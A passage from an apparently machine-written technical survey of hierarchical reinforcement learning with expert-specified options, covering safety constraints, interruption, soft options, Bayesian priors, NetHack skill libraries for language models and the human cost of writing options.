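where k is a positive number. Let b be the spare distance to the car in front and k be 0.5 per second. With 20 metres to spare, the gap may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. With 2 metres to spare, it may shrink by at most 1 metre per second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. (A driver controls acceleration rather than speed, so the cars need a more elaborate version of the same idea.)

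At every step, a small optimisation program finds the best action that satisfies all these constraints. The learning algorithm can adjust the program's settings, such as how much effort to use and how early to slow down, but it can't switch off the constraints. So the low-level policy can experiment with its settings and still produce only permitted actions.

The cars had to get through merging lanes, intersections and similar bottlenecks. Ahmad and colleagues report that almost 100% of them reached their destinations from the beginning of training, even though the program used only an approximate model of how a car moves. In the final tests, one version of the method succeeded for 97% of cars at the intersection and 99% in the other four settings. The best of the four comparison methods ranged from 11% at a tollgate to 85% at a roundabout.

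Success depended on both the constraints and the high-level policy. When the researchers ignored the road-edge constraints at random half the time, success fell to 60% at the roundabout and 55% where the road narrowed. When the cars chose their options at random with the constraints still in force, success was 68% at the roundabout and 65% where the road narrowed.

Even at a 99% success rate, ten cars in every 1,000 fail. Some of them only get stuck and run out of time, but not all. When the researchers narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, and some cars hit the edge of the road. Ahmad and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe if they start safe and always satisfy the constraints, but evidently not every car met those conditions. For example, a car may be boxed in with no permitted action left, or it may not move quite as the model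 predicts.

### Falling back on a trusted policy

A designer who has no reliable formula for safety may still have a controller that is slow but safe. The method of Wendl and colleagues lets an agent experiment for as long as this controller could still rescue it. Before each action, it adds up

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then using the fallback

The fallback takes over if the cost so far plus an action's estimated cost reaches the limit. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, an action with an estimate of 3 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 5 is not. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the fallback takes over less often.

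The agent stayed within its limit throughout training in all five of their simulated tasks with altered physics. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a point behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car learned to earn about twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the limit during training.

The check from Wendl and colleagues could also run inside an option while the agent learns it, although they did not use options. A handwritten controller that stands in for an option template could serve as the fallback, as long as it is safe as well as effective. Their proof assumes a well-calibrated model and a safe fallback, and it concerns the expected cost per episode, so it doesn't rule out a single serious accident.

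### What a guarantee would need

A safety guarantee for the whole agent depends on a correct description of the hazards. In the highway example, a gap of 56 metres is safe if both cars brake at 5 m/s². But if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres instead of 40, and the agent's car hits it. The gap would still have passed the braking rule, and further checks against the same rule would not reveal the mistake.

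Someone also has to verify the low-level controllers. Testing alone is slow. To be 95% confident that an option causes an accident in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, one would need about 3,000 consecutive accident-free attempts. Further training changes the low-level policy, so the count would have to start again. Constraints on every action avoid much of this work because they apply to whatever the agent learns, but someone then has to verify the model behind the constraints.

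Finally, options that are safe separately must also be safe in sequence. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) gives a condition for this. Every planned exit state of one option must be a valid start state for any option that may follow. The states must include everything that matters for safety. If the parcel robot leaves "pass door" at full speed, and "place parcel" is safe only from a standstill, the sequence is unsafe even if the robot is in the right place.

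An option that stops early can break this condition, because it may stop outside its planned exit states. For example, a lane change that ends halfway leaves the car across two lanes. De Cooman and Suykens address this by letting the emergency option start in any state, so the agent always has an option available. But that doesn't prove that the emergency option works from every state, since braking across two lanes may be unsafe with a lorry close behind.

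An earlier version of the compositional method, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), starts with what are in effect option templates. It works out how reliable each option must be for the whole task to succeed often enough, then trains the options to meet those targets. For example, if a task requires three options in a row to succeed and must be completed at least 95% of the time, each option needs a success rate of about 98.3%. These targets apply only to the trained options and don't limit what the agent does while learning them. To keep exploration safe, the designer still needs a simulator or constraints on each action from the first step of training.

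## Letting the agent depart from the specified options

An agent that can only run an expert's options cannot correct their faults, however long it trains. Suppose an expert wrote the parcel robot's skills in code and made three mistakes. The expert left out an option for pushing the door handle. The "pass door" option ends too late, because it runs until the robot reaches the middle of the office, although the desk is just inside the door. The "take parcel" option has a poor low-level policy that grips the parcel by one corner, so the robot often drops it.

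Each mistake adds to the permanent loss in Fruit and Lazaric's decomposition, and the robot can stop incurring this loss only by departing from its options. It could use primitive actions directly, stop an option early, or treat the expert's behaviour as a default that it can change with experience.

### Keeping primitive actions available

The simplest remedy is to let the agent choose primitive actions as well as options. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested this on language models playing NetHack. They wrote CodeHack, a library of Python skills, and gave the models 78 of them, such as exploring a level, fighting a nearby monster or picking up armour. The language model acts as the high-level policy, reading a text description of the game and naming the next skill. Any skill can start in any situation, and it stops when it has finished, when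 it can't continue, or when something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health.

Fourteen models played with primitive actions only, with skills only, and with both, which Cupiał and colleagues call mixed control. Without any training on the game, the models averaged:

| | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Game score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
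| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |

The progress measure uses records of human games to estimate how often a player who got that far would go on to win. By every measure, skills helped a great deal, and adding primitive actions to them slightly lowered the average. None of the models came close to winning, which requires going down more than 50 levels and back up.

The averages combine models with very different results. Gemma-4-E4B reached level 2.06 with skills alone and 2.72 with both skills and primitive actions. Gemma3-12B dropped from 1.77 with skills alone to 1.11 with both, and it never left the first level with primitive actions alone.

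Extra choices make an untrained agent less likely to pick the right ones. At the locked door, an untrained agent with four options has a one in 16 chance of picking the right two in a row. If it can also choose any of the four moves, that chance falls to one in 64, which is still far better than with moves alone.

*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) found the same trade-off with 16 options in a simulated maze. Agents that could choose among only a few options at a time learned faster at first but performed worse in the end. The paper's method replaces each option's start set with a learned weight, called an interest function. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to its weight times the probability that the high-level policy gives it, so the agent would choose between two equally likely options with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 90% and 10% of the time, respectively.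 This could correct an expert's careless start sets or poor choice of options. In the single-task tests, however, the weights had to correct a high-level policy that chose at random, which is easier to correct than a person's plausible mistakes.

### What training added

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, with the increase in game score as the reward. Averaged over the two models, the deepest level they reached was:

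| | Before training | After training | Gain relative to primitive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Both | 1.65 | 4.89 | 8.6 |
| Skills | 2.47 | 5.18 | 7.2 |

Mixed control has the larger gain only because it started lower. It finished slightly behind skills alone.

The advantage of skills is also largest when measured by depth. The agents were trained to increase game score, and their gain in score was 1.7 times as large with skills alone as with primitive actions alone, and 1.9 times as large with both. For progress towards winning, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.7. Agents with only primitive actions evidently learned to score without going deeper, probably by killing monsters near the start.

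Every agent had 264 gradient updates, with the same number of decisions per update. But one decision to explore can take many steps in the game, so the agents with skills took more game steps in total. This is a reasonable comparison when the language model's decisions are the scarce resource, and the agents with skills also improved faster per hour of training. It would be a poor comparison for a robot, where every movement takes time.

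Training taught the models when to use the skills but never changed the skills themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an agent could have learned such skills or repaired a bad one.

The Llama model kept using primitive actions after training. Under mixed control, they made up 33% of its calls before training and 32% afterwards. But in the median game, their share fell from 33% to 20%, while the share of skills rose from 41% to 78%, partly because the model produced fewer invalid commands.

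### When a skill is missing

Primitive actions should matter most when the skill library is incomplete. To test this, Cupiał and colleagues divided the skills into five families, removed one family at a time, and had Gemma-4-31B play 64 games with each reduced library. Performance generally fell less when the model also had primitive actions.

Removing the skills for exploration and navigation, including those for using stairs, hurt performance most, with or without primitive actions. The model could still walk one step at a time, but it did so badly, averaging level 1.05 with primitive actions alone. A few primitive actions can replace a missing skill for dropping an object, but hundreds of them are a poor replacement for a skill that explores a whole level.

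In two games, GPT-5, a 2025 model, worked around a short gap in what the skills covered. In one, a guard found the character in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold, but the library had no skill for this. GPT-5 used two primitive commands to drop all 650 pieces, walked along the exit corridor and went back to the exploration skill. In the other, the ranged combat skill stopped without acting because it found no suitable weapon. GPT-5 threw a javelin with primitive commands, killed the monster, and then used a skill to pick up its weapons.

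The model was slow to identify that it needed primitive commands. Before dropping the gold, it opened and closed unrelated menus and walked north and back. Cupiał and colleagues observed that GPT-5 sometimes switches too late or uses primitive actions aimlessly. They chose these two games as illustrations and did not count how often such recoveries succeed.

### Interrupting an option

Primitive actions don't help while an option is still running. If "pass door" takes the robot past the desk, the robot can't put the parcel down until it has walked too far.

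The standard remedy, which Sutton and colleagues analysed in 1999, is to interrupt option o in state s whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with the option and V(s) is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. If carrying on to the middle of the office is worth 0.5 and choosing again is worth 0.8, the robot should stop. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, this rule never lowers the expected reward if the options are fixed and the values are correct. The designer can also decide how often to apply it: checking at every step gives the most flexibility, and checking less often saves computation.

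*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves the same result for average reward and tests it in the four-room grid. The agent had only options that lead to exits, and its goal was not at an exit. The best it could do without interruption was go to a nearby exit and rely on random moves to reach the goal. Interruption let the agent stop an option as it passed the goal, usually in the square just above, and switch to another, so it earned more reward per step. This removes much of the disadvantage that Sutton and colleagues had found for exit options when the goal was in the middle of a room.

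CodeHack uses a cruder form of interruption. After every game step, a program checks for events such as a loss of health or a new enemy within reach, and returns control to the language model if it finds one. This needs no value estimates, but someone has to think of the events in advance. A safety interruption works the same way, with a hazard as the trigger.

Interruption is riskier while the agent is still learning its options. Klissarov and colleagues warn that the agent may learn to stop every option after a single step, which amounts to flat learning. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) describes an earlier remedy, which adds a term that discourages very short options. *Learning to Interrupt* (2018), which combined options based on human knowledge with learned interruption, suggests switching interruption off at the start of training. Its agent without interruption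 did well at first but ended up worse.

### Execution loss and policy loss

Interrupting a trained agent's options recovers only part of the performance lost by committing to them, because the agent may have learned the wrong plan. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, October 2026) separates two losses. Execution loss comes from running a trained high-level policy without letting it reconsider. Policy loss comes from having trained that policy on the assumption that it could not reconsider.

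In one example, an agent walks around a ring-shaped corridor. It starts near the bottom right corner, its goal is the top left corner, and every step gives a reward of -1. Each option leads to a square exactly five steps away. Going left and then up takes 12 steps, while going right, up and then along the top takes 14.

Each route has a shortcut that works 50% of the time. When the agent enters the bottom left-hand corner, it may slide two squares up, and when it enters the bottom right-hand corner, it may jump straight to the top right-hand corner.

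An agent that commits to its options can't use either shortcut. Its first option on the left-hand route ends one square above the corner, so if the agent slides past that square, it walks back down to finish the option. The left-hand route therefore always takes 12 steps. The right-hand route always takes 14, because the agent walks back down after a jump, so an agent trained to commit learns to go left.

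If the same agent can reconsider at every step after training, it keeps going up when it slides. It then takes 10 steps half the time and 12 the other half, for an average of 11.

An agent trained to reconsider finds a better plan. It takes one step to the bottom right-hand corner and, if it doesn't jump, steps off the square and back on to try again. Each further try costs two steps, and on average it needs one. Five steps along the top complete the trip, for a total of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. If this agent had to commit after all, it would take the right-hand route and need 14 steps. The average returns are:

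| High-level policy | Commits when deployed | Reconsiders when deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to commit | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to reconsider | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1 (from −12 to −11), and the policy loss is 3 (from −11 to −8). Allowing interruption after training would alone recover a quarter of the total loss.

Liu and Jing prove that, with two levels, letting the agent reconsider its option at every step never hurts a high-level policy that is optimal when the agent commits to each option until it ends. They give a counterexample with more levels, where reconsidering can hurt because a subtask in the middle of the hierarchy may have different rewards from the whole task. The proof also assumes optimal policies and exact values. An agent with poor value estimates could waste time switching back and forth, so it may be safer to interrupt an option only when the estimated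 gain exceeds a small margin.

### Commit while learning, reconsider when deployed

Letting the agent reconsider at every step from the start has two drawbacks. At the locked door, an untrained agent with four options would have to pick the right one eight times in a row, which is as unlikely as finding the eight right moves without options. Also, when another option replaces one before it ends, the steps that follow no longer show what the first would have done.

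Liu and Jing therefore recommend that the agent commit to its options while collecting data and reconsider at every step when deployed. To avoid policy loss, the high-level policy also has to learn from a target that assumes it can reconsider:

Q(s, o) ← r + γ max Q(s′, o′)

Here s′ is the state after a single step, even if option o is still running, and r is the reward for that step. The usual target for options is computed only after the option has stopped. Runs in which the agent commits to an option still provide suitable data, because every step shows what the option does in that state.

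A two-stage version trains the agent to commit first, then fixes the options and retrains the high-level policy while it reconsiders at every step. Liu and Jing compared both versions with ordinary option-critic on the four-room grid. They added random slips to a neighbouring square in one set of tests and random jumps to any free square in another. With a one-in-three chance of such an event on each move, the average number of steps to the goal was:

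| Task | Trained to commit, commits | Trained to commit, reconsiders | One-stage training, reconsiders | Two-stage training, reconsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Jumps, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
| Jumps, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

In all twelve settings tested, reconsidering helped the agent that had been trained to commit, and both new training methods helped further. Two-stage training may fall behind because its options were trained in the situations where the old high-level policy called them, and they stay fixed when the changed policy calls them in new ones.

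The agent had learned these options itself, and option-critic's low-level policies often settle on wrong actions. Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving a bad option rather than from better timing, so the gain might be smaller with good handwritten options.

Results on simulated robots were more mixed. Letting a trained agent reconsider its subgoals raised its success rate from 49% to 72% in a randomised navigation task for a four-legged robot, but by only two or three percentage points in three other tasks. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) likewise found that dropping outdated subgoals helped considerably in two noisy tasks but made no difference in most tasks without randomness. An agent usually has little reason to depart from an option if nothing unexpected happens during it.

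### Penalising departures from a reference

Interruption lets the agent leave an option but doesn't improve the option's own behaviour. For that, the low-level policy has to change. One way to allow this without losing the expert's knowledge is to make departures costly but possible. At each step, the agent maximises

r − w log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

where π(a|s) is the probability that its policy chooses action a in state s, π₀(a|s) is the probability under the reference behaviour, and w is a weight. Averaged over the agent's choices, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same.

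*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows what the best policy looks like under this penalty. It takes the reference probabilities and reweights them by value:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × exp( Q(s, a) / w )

where Q also counts any later penalties. Suppose the reference behaviour at a junction is to take a long corridor 90% of the time and a shortcut 10% of the time. The corridor is worth 0.5 and the shortcut 1. The best policy then depends on w as follows:

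| Weight w | Chance of taking the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

The larger the weight w, the more closely the agent follows the expert's usual choices rather than its value estimates. The right weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards double, w must also double to keep the policy the same.

More experience makes the value estimates more accurate but doesn't weaken the penalty. Even after a million trips, an agent with w = 1 would take the shortcut only 15% of the time. If the expert's behaviour was just a guess about what works, the designer should reduce w during training, as Prakash and colleagues did with the weight on their language model's advice.

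The penalty also can't correct a reference that rules out an action completely. If π₀ never pushes the door handle, pushing it has an infinite penalty, so the agent will never try. The designer can avoid this by giving every action a small probability. Suppose pushing the handle has a reference probability of 1% and is worth 1, and every other action is worth 0. The best policy pushes it more than 99% of the time at w = 0.1 but only about 7% of the time at w = 0.5.

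### Soft options

*Multitask Soft Option Learning* (Igl, Gambardella et al., 2020) applies this penalty to options. For each new task, the agent receives a copy of every option, which it may change, but it is penalised wherever the copy departs from the original. An infinite penalty weight keeps the options fixed, as in the classical case. If the weight is zero, the originals serve only as a starting point, and the agent may soon unlearn useful behaviour.

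The penalty has three parts, which cover the choice of option, the low-level policy and the ending. The reference distribution over options is uniform, so picking one of four options with certainty adds a penalty of w log 4, or about 1.4w. This penalty applies only when an option ends, which discourages needless switching. If the original option would continue with a probability of 0.95, stopping it adds a penalty of about 3w, while continuing adds only 0.05w. The agent can therefore correct a badly timed ending when the gain outweighs the penalty.

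Igl and colleagues tested this in a version of the taxi game. They trained options on the original pick-up and drop-off points, then moved those points by one square so that the options were slightly wrong. An agent limited to these fixed options could no longer solve the task. An agent that could also use primitive actions eventually succeeded, but it learned more slowly than a flat agent starting from scratch. An agent with soft options adapted quickly. It did about as well as the flat agent on a small grid and learned much faster on a larger one, where exploration was harder.

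The options came from earlier training rather than from a person, but a person could easily make the same mistake of putting a location one square off. The result is also a reason not to read too much into mixed control's success in NetHack. CodeHack's skills mostly worked, and a language model could infer from their names when to use them, whereas the taxi agent had to learn by trial and error that its options led to the wrong squares.

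To use this method with a code skill, a designer has to turn the program into a policy that assigns a probability to each action. For example, the skill's usual action could have a probability of 95%, and the other actions could share the remaining 5%.

### Bayesian priors over a task hierarchy

A divergence penalty keeps its strength unless someone lowers it, whereas a Bayesian prior loses influence as data accumulate. Suppose an expert believes that a robot's moves succeed 85% of the time, with as much confidence as if they had seen 17 successes in 20 moves, but the real rate is 50%. After 100 real moves with 50 successes, the estimate is (17 + 50)/120, or 56%. After 1,000 moves with 500 successes, it is 51%.

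In *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and Ray (2012) combined priors of this kind with a human-specified MAXQ hierarchy. One set of priors covers the effects and rewards of primitive actions. The agent repeatedly samples a possible environment from its beliefs, practises in a simulation of it, acts in the real environment and updates its beliefs.

They tested this in a taxi game and in a game about collecting gold and wood. With an uninformative prior, the method learned faster than ordinary MAXQ in the taxi game and about equally fast in the other. With a good prior, it learned almost immediately in both. But the good prior was what the agent had learned in earlier training, so this is a best case, and few experts could provide a prior that good.

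The hierarchy was still useful when the agent had good prior knowledge of its actions. In the collecting game, a flat Bayesian agent with the good prior did not converge, because it knew how each action worked but not that it should gather first and deposit afterwards. The hierarchy also made the simulations faster. In the taxi game, 500 episodes with an uninformative prior took 205 seconds with the hierarchy and 4,684 without it. Ordinary MAXQ took about two seconds.

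A second set of priors covers the pseudo-rewards, which Dietterich had admitted are hard for a designer to set. Ideally, the pseudo-reward for ending a subtask in a given state equals the reward the agent can expect from there until the whole task is over. After a subtask ends, Cao and Ray's agent records the reward that followed, updates its belief about that ending and draws a new pseudo-reward from the updated belief. It therefore tries different pseudo-rewards, as other agents try different actions.

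In a taxi game that allowed drop-offs in the wrong place, and in a maze of hallways, this Bayesian approach produced policies as good as those from hand-set pseudo-rewards, and often did so sooner. Setting all pseudo-rewards to zero gave worse results, and updating them with an ordinary non-Bayesian learning rule also failed. Jonsson and colleagues (2026) have since proposed conditions that a designer's pseudo-rewards should meet.

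The agent can overturn the expert's beliefs about the environment and about which subtask endings are good, but it can't change the subtasks themselves. If none of them lets the agent open a door, more data won't help it do so.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The methods repair different things:

| Remedy | Missing option | Badly timed ending | Poor low-level behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | Fill gaps of a few steps | Help only after the option has stopped | Let the agent avoid the option |
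| Interruption | Helps if parts of other options can fill the gap | Repairs options that run too long | Limits the damage |
| Soft options | Help if an existing option is close to the missing one | Repair it if the ending can change too | Repair it |
| Bayesian priors over a hierarchy | No help | Change which ending the agent prefers, not when the subtask may stop | Repair it if a wrong pseudo-reward or a wrong belief about the environment caused it |

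An option that stops too soon is usually less of a problem than one that runs too long, because the agent can often start it again. For the parcel robot, the designer would add a primitive action for pushing the handle, allow interruption during "pass door", and make "take parcel" a soft option. The drawback of making all three changes at once is that each gives the agent more to learn.

### Reading the training curves

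When options limit an agent, its reward typically rises quickly and then levels off below what other agents achieve. All three faults can produce this pattern. The agents with few choices in Khetarpal and colleagues' maze showed it, as did the agent without interruption in *Learning to Interrupt*. To tell the faults apart, the designer needs a separate success curve for each option and some test runs.

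The designer can spot poor low-level behaviour in the success curves for single options. If "take parcel" works 60% of the time and the robot can't retry, it will deliver at most 60% of its parcels, however good its other options are. A code skill's curve will stay flat from the start, while a learned option's curve will rise and then level off. This is worth checking first, because an unreliable option also distorts the other tests. If the designer then makes the option soft and its success rate starts to rise, the low-level policy was probably the problem.

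If every option reaches its subgoal but the task reward has levelled off, the options may be ending at the wrong times. The designer can check this without further training by testing the same agent twice, once committing to each option until it ends and once reconsidering at every step. Any reliable difference is execution loss. In Liu and Jing's task with random jumps and four options, the agent would have taken 138 steps when committing and 110 when reconsidering.

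A small difference doesn't rule out a problem with the endings, because most of the loss may be policy loss, as it was in the ring-shaped corridor. To check, the designer can continue training with the one-step target. If the reward starts to climb again, the high-level policy had learned a plan suited to following each option until it ends.

If the options work and letting the agent reconsider them doesn't help, an option is probably missing. Adding primitive actions should then slow early learning but raise final performance. The expert can also plot how often and where the agent uses primitive actions. Heavy use in one kind of situation, such as in front of a closed door, shows which option to write next. Calls to a skill that end without a single step, as in the vault, also suggest that an option is missing.

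These comparisons need several training runs. With slips and four options, Liu and Jing's committed agents averaged 48.8 steps with a standard deviation of 38.8 across policies, so comparing only one pair of curves could easily lead someone to diagnose the wrong fault.

If the agent has primitive actions but learns more slowly than a flat agent from the start, as in Igl and colleagues' taxi game, its options are steering it toward the wrong behavior. The designer should soften or remove them.

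## Counting what the expert's knowledge costs

People spend time writing options and then finding and fixing faults in them, such as an option that ends too late. Papers on options usually plot reward against training steps, which shows how much experience the options saved but not how much human work they took. An agent that needs a tenth of the experience may still cost more overall if an engineer spent a month on its options.

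### A ledger of expert cost

To compare methods, a designer can list the human work under eight headings:

| Entry | Example | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Naming the subtasks and writing their start and end conditions | Number of options and of drafts |
| Subgoal detectors | Writing the test for "holding parcel" | Number of facts to detect |
| Handwritten controllers | Programming a slow routine for picking up a block | Number of options that need one |
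| Simulator changes | Letting the agent jump to a state in which it has an axe | Number of jumps and their side effects |
| Labels | Naming the right subgoal after a failure | Number and length of failed episodes |
| Inspections | Answering "pass" or "fail" | Number of episodes |
| Live interventions | Taking over when the robot gets stuck | Time the robot spends running |
| Repair | Finding a faulty option, changing it and testing again | Number of faults |

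The first four mostly require a fixed amount of expert effort up front, whether the agent then trains for a hundred episodes or a million. The effort spent on labels, inspections and interventions grows as training goes on. A method that requires a lot of effort up front can therefore take less total effort than the alternatives over a long training run, but more over a short one.

A designer can often replace one kind of expert work with another. In Montezuma's Revenge, Le and colleagues used a fixed order of subgoals and four detectors instead of labelling by hand. Each detector watches a small rectangle of the screen and registers success when at least 30% of the pixels inside it have changed. Automating the labels probably saved a lot of time, because some training runs used more than 20,000 of them. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people took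 about 4.4 seconds just to label a word as positive or negative. At that speed, 20,000 labels would take about 24 hours.

### The cost of labelling

Le and colleagues also worked out how much labelling a hierarchy saves when the agent learns by imitation at both levels, as in hg-DAgger. In their cost model, labelling costs one unit per decision, and an inspection costs one unit however long the attempt was. For an episode of n subgoals with h primitive actions each, the costs are:

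- C_high = n for labelling the subgoals;
- C_low = h for labelling the primitive actions of one option;
- C_full = nh for labelling every primitive action in the episode;
- I_sub = 1 for inspecting one subgoal, and I_task = 1 for inspecting the whole task.

The proofs assume a simple learner called the halving algorithm. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies and always does what most of them would do. When the expert corrects it, it discards every candidate that was wrong, which is at least half of the list. With 1,024 candidates, it can make at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes.

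Let M be the number of candidate high-level policies and L the number of candidate low-level policies for each subgoal. There are G subgoals, of which the expert uses G*. The first theorem states that, over T episodes, the expert's total cost with hg-DAgger is at most

T × I_task + (log₂M + G* log₂L) × (C_high + n × I_sub) + G* log₂L × C_low

The first term covers inspecting every episode. The second covers labeling the subgoals and inspecting the options, which the expert does after a failed episode. An episode can fail because the agent chose a wrong subgoal, which happens at most log₂M times, or because it chose well but carried out an option badly, which happens at most log₂L times for each subgoal the expert uses. The third term covers labeling primitive actions, which the expert does only after the second kind of failure.

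The second theorem covers flat DAgger, where the expert labels every primitive action of each failed episode. The total cost is at most

T × I_task + (log₂M + G log₂L) × C_full

The logarithms are almost the same because the flat learner chooses among the same behaviours. Each of its candidates combines one high-level policy with one low-level policy per subgoal, which gives M × Lᴳ candidates.

To compare the two, leave out the inspection of whole episodes, which both methods need. Since G* is at most G, the rest of the first bound is at most (log₂M + G log₂L) × (C_high + n × I_sub + C_low). Dividing by the second bound cancels the logarithms:

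cost ratio ≤ (C_high + n × I_sub + C_low) / C_full = (n + n + h) / (nh)

| Subgoals per episode | Actions per subgoal | Cost relative to flat labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30/100 = 30% |
| 100 | 100 | 300/10,000 = 3% |
| 2 | 50 | 54/100 = 54% |
| 50 | 2 | 102/100 = 102% |

The last two rows show that a lopsided hierarchy saves much less, or nothing. The result also depends on inspections taking little effort. If the expert had to watch each option from start to finish, an inspection in the first row would take 10 units instead of 1, and the ratio would rise to (10 + 100 + 10)/100, or 120%.

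Inspecting whole episodes can also offset much of the hierarchy's saving. Suppose log₂M is 20, log₂L is 30, and the expert uses all five subgoals. With ten subgoals per episode and ten actions per subgoal, labels and subgoal inspections require at most 4,900 units with the hierarchy and 17,000 without it, a ratio of 29%. But over 10,000 episodes, inspecting each one adds 10,000 units to both totals, which raises the ratio to 55% (14,900 to 27,000). A program that recognises success would spare the expert these inspections.

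The theorems assume that the lists of candidate policies are finite and include the expert's own policies (realizability). They also assume that the learner imitates the expert at both levels, using the halving algorithm, and that the flat learner knows nothing about the hierarchy. The ratio compares two upper bounds, so the real saving may be larger or smaller. In Le and colleagues' maze, hg-DAgger did need only a fraction of the action labels that flat DAgger needed, and it used most of them early in training. A program supplied the labels, so the experiment counted them but could not show how long a person would have taken to provide them.

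The bound does not cover hg-DAgger/Q, a hybrid that learns its low-level policies by reinforcement learning. Q-learning improves by trial and error instead of by correction, so the proof does not limit how often an option can fail. Each failed episode requires another n subgoal labels, so a thousand failed episodes with ten subgoals each would require 10,000 labels. The designer can estimate the total only from a trial run.

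### When specification pays

Specifying options pays when

cost of specification < episodes saved × price of an episode

The value of options depends as much on the time and money each episode takes as on the number of episodes saved. At the locked door, good ready-made options cut the average number of tries before the first success from 65,536 to 16. In a simulator that runs 1,000 tries per second, the 65,520 saved tries would have taken about a minute, so the options are hardly worth writing. On a robot that needs a minute per try, they would have taken 1,092 hours, or more than 45 days nonstop. If running the robot costs $30 an hour, the options save about $33,000.

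The effort counted for specifying options has to include designs that fail. If each design takes ten hours and one in four works, a designer should expect to spend 40 hours to get one that works, plus the training runs needed to identify the three bad designs.

Options can also change the price of an episode, especially when the high-level policy is a language model, because every decision then costs money. In the NetHack experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, an average game cost $4.35 with primitive actions, $1.36 with both primitive actions and skills, and $0.59 with skills alone. With skills alone, the models made about a fifth as many decisions per game as with primitive actions.

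Suppose the CodeHack library cost $20,000 to write. It saves $3.76 per game, so it pays for itself after about 5,320 games. But this average depends heavily on one expensive model:

| Model | Primitive actions | Skills | Games needed to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | $4.35 | $0.59 | 5,320 |
| GPT-5 | $50.41 | $6.44 | 455 |
| Average of the other 13 | $0.80 | $0.14 | about 30,000 |
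| Gemma3-12B | $0.01 | $0.03 | never |

Gemma3-12B cost less without skills, probably because its games ended early. It never left the first level, and a game stops after 150 steps without progress. A low cost per episode can therefore be a sign of failure, so a designer should also check what the agent achieved.

These are the costs of running models that had no training on the game, so they don't show whether the library saves more in training than it costs. Cupiał and colleagues finished each training run in under a day on eight H100 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is at most $576, so a $20,000 library costs about as much as 35 runs. We can't tell how many episodes the skills saved, because the agents with only primitive actions never got as deep into the dungeon as the agents with skills. The designer therefore has to weigh the library's cost against the value of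 the better result.

### Hours missing from published studies

The $20,000 is an assumption because Cupiał and colleagues don't report how long they worked on the library. They describe writing the skills, testing them in games played by people and by GPT-5, and fixing the failures they found. At $6.44 each, 100 test games by GPT-5 would add $644.

Dutta and colleagues note that their option templates need human effort only at the beginning, unlike methods that need a person throughout training. This reduces the number of labels and interventions people must provide. But the initial work included designing the hierarchies, making jumps possible in the crafting game, and writing controllers for block stacking and football. Dutta and colleagues report how many episodes and steps the training took, but not how many hours people spent on this work.

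Le and colleagues counted the effort of labeling and inspection but not of choosing subgoals or writing detectors. The largest omission in all these studies is probably the time spent on options that didn't work. Authors sometimes mention a failed design, such as the reward that taught Nouri and colleagues' robot arm to hold a cube partway up, or the program that let Andre and Russell's mail robot loiter, but they rarely say how long it took to notice and fix the problem. Readers who apply the method to their own task will have to go through this stage too, without knowing how much time to allow for it.

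A few recent studies have measured parts of the ledger. *MOTIO* (2026) comes closest to covering specification. In this system, an AI agent watches videos of people doing a task, writes a program for a humanoid robot, tests it in simulation and revises it until a person approves. For 33 skills, the median figures up to the first approval were:

- 97 minutes of work by the agent, including waiting for its tools;
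- 2.8 hours from request to approval, including breaks and human review;
- 18 saved versions of the skill;
- one substantial request from a person for changes.

The 18 versions are a rare record of how many attempts come before a working skill. The human work also seems small, though *MOTIO* does not separate human review time from the rest of the 2.8 hours. If language models can write code skills this easily for other tasks, specification may take far less work than it did when programmers wrote every skill, and checking may become the larger task.

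*SkillLens* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 20 people took to diagnose and fix faulty skills, which were packages of instructions and scripts for language models. Some people used a tool that links changes in performance to changes in the skill, and others used a baseline system. People found the tool easier to use and less demanding than the baseline. A study of option repair could take the same measurements. Developers interviewed for the paper also said that fixing one case can break others that used to work. Options have the same problem when changing how one ends leaves the next in an unfamiliar state, so estimates of repair effort should include retesting the whole sequence.

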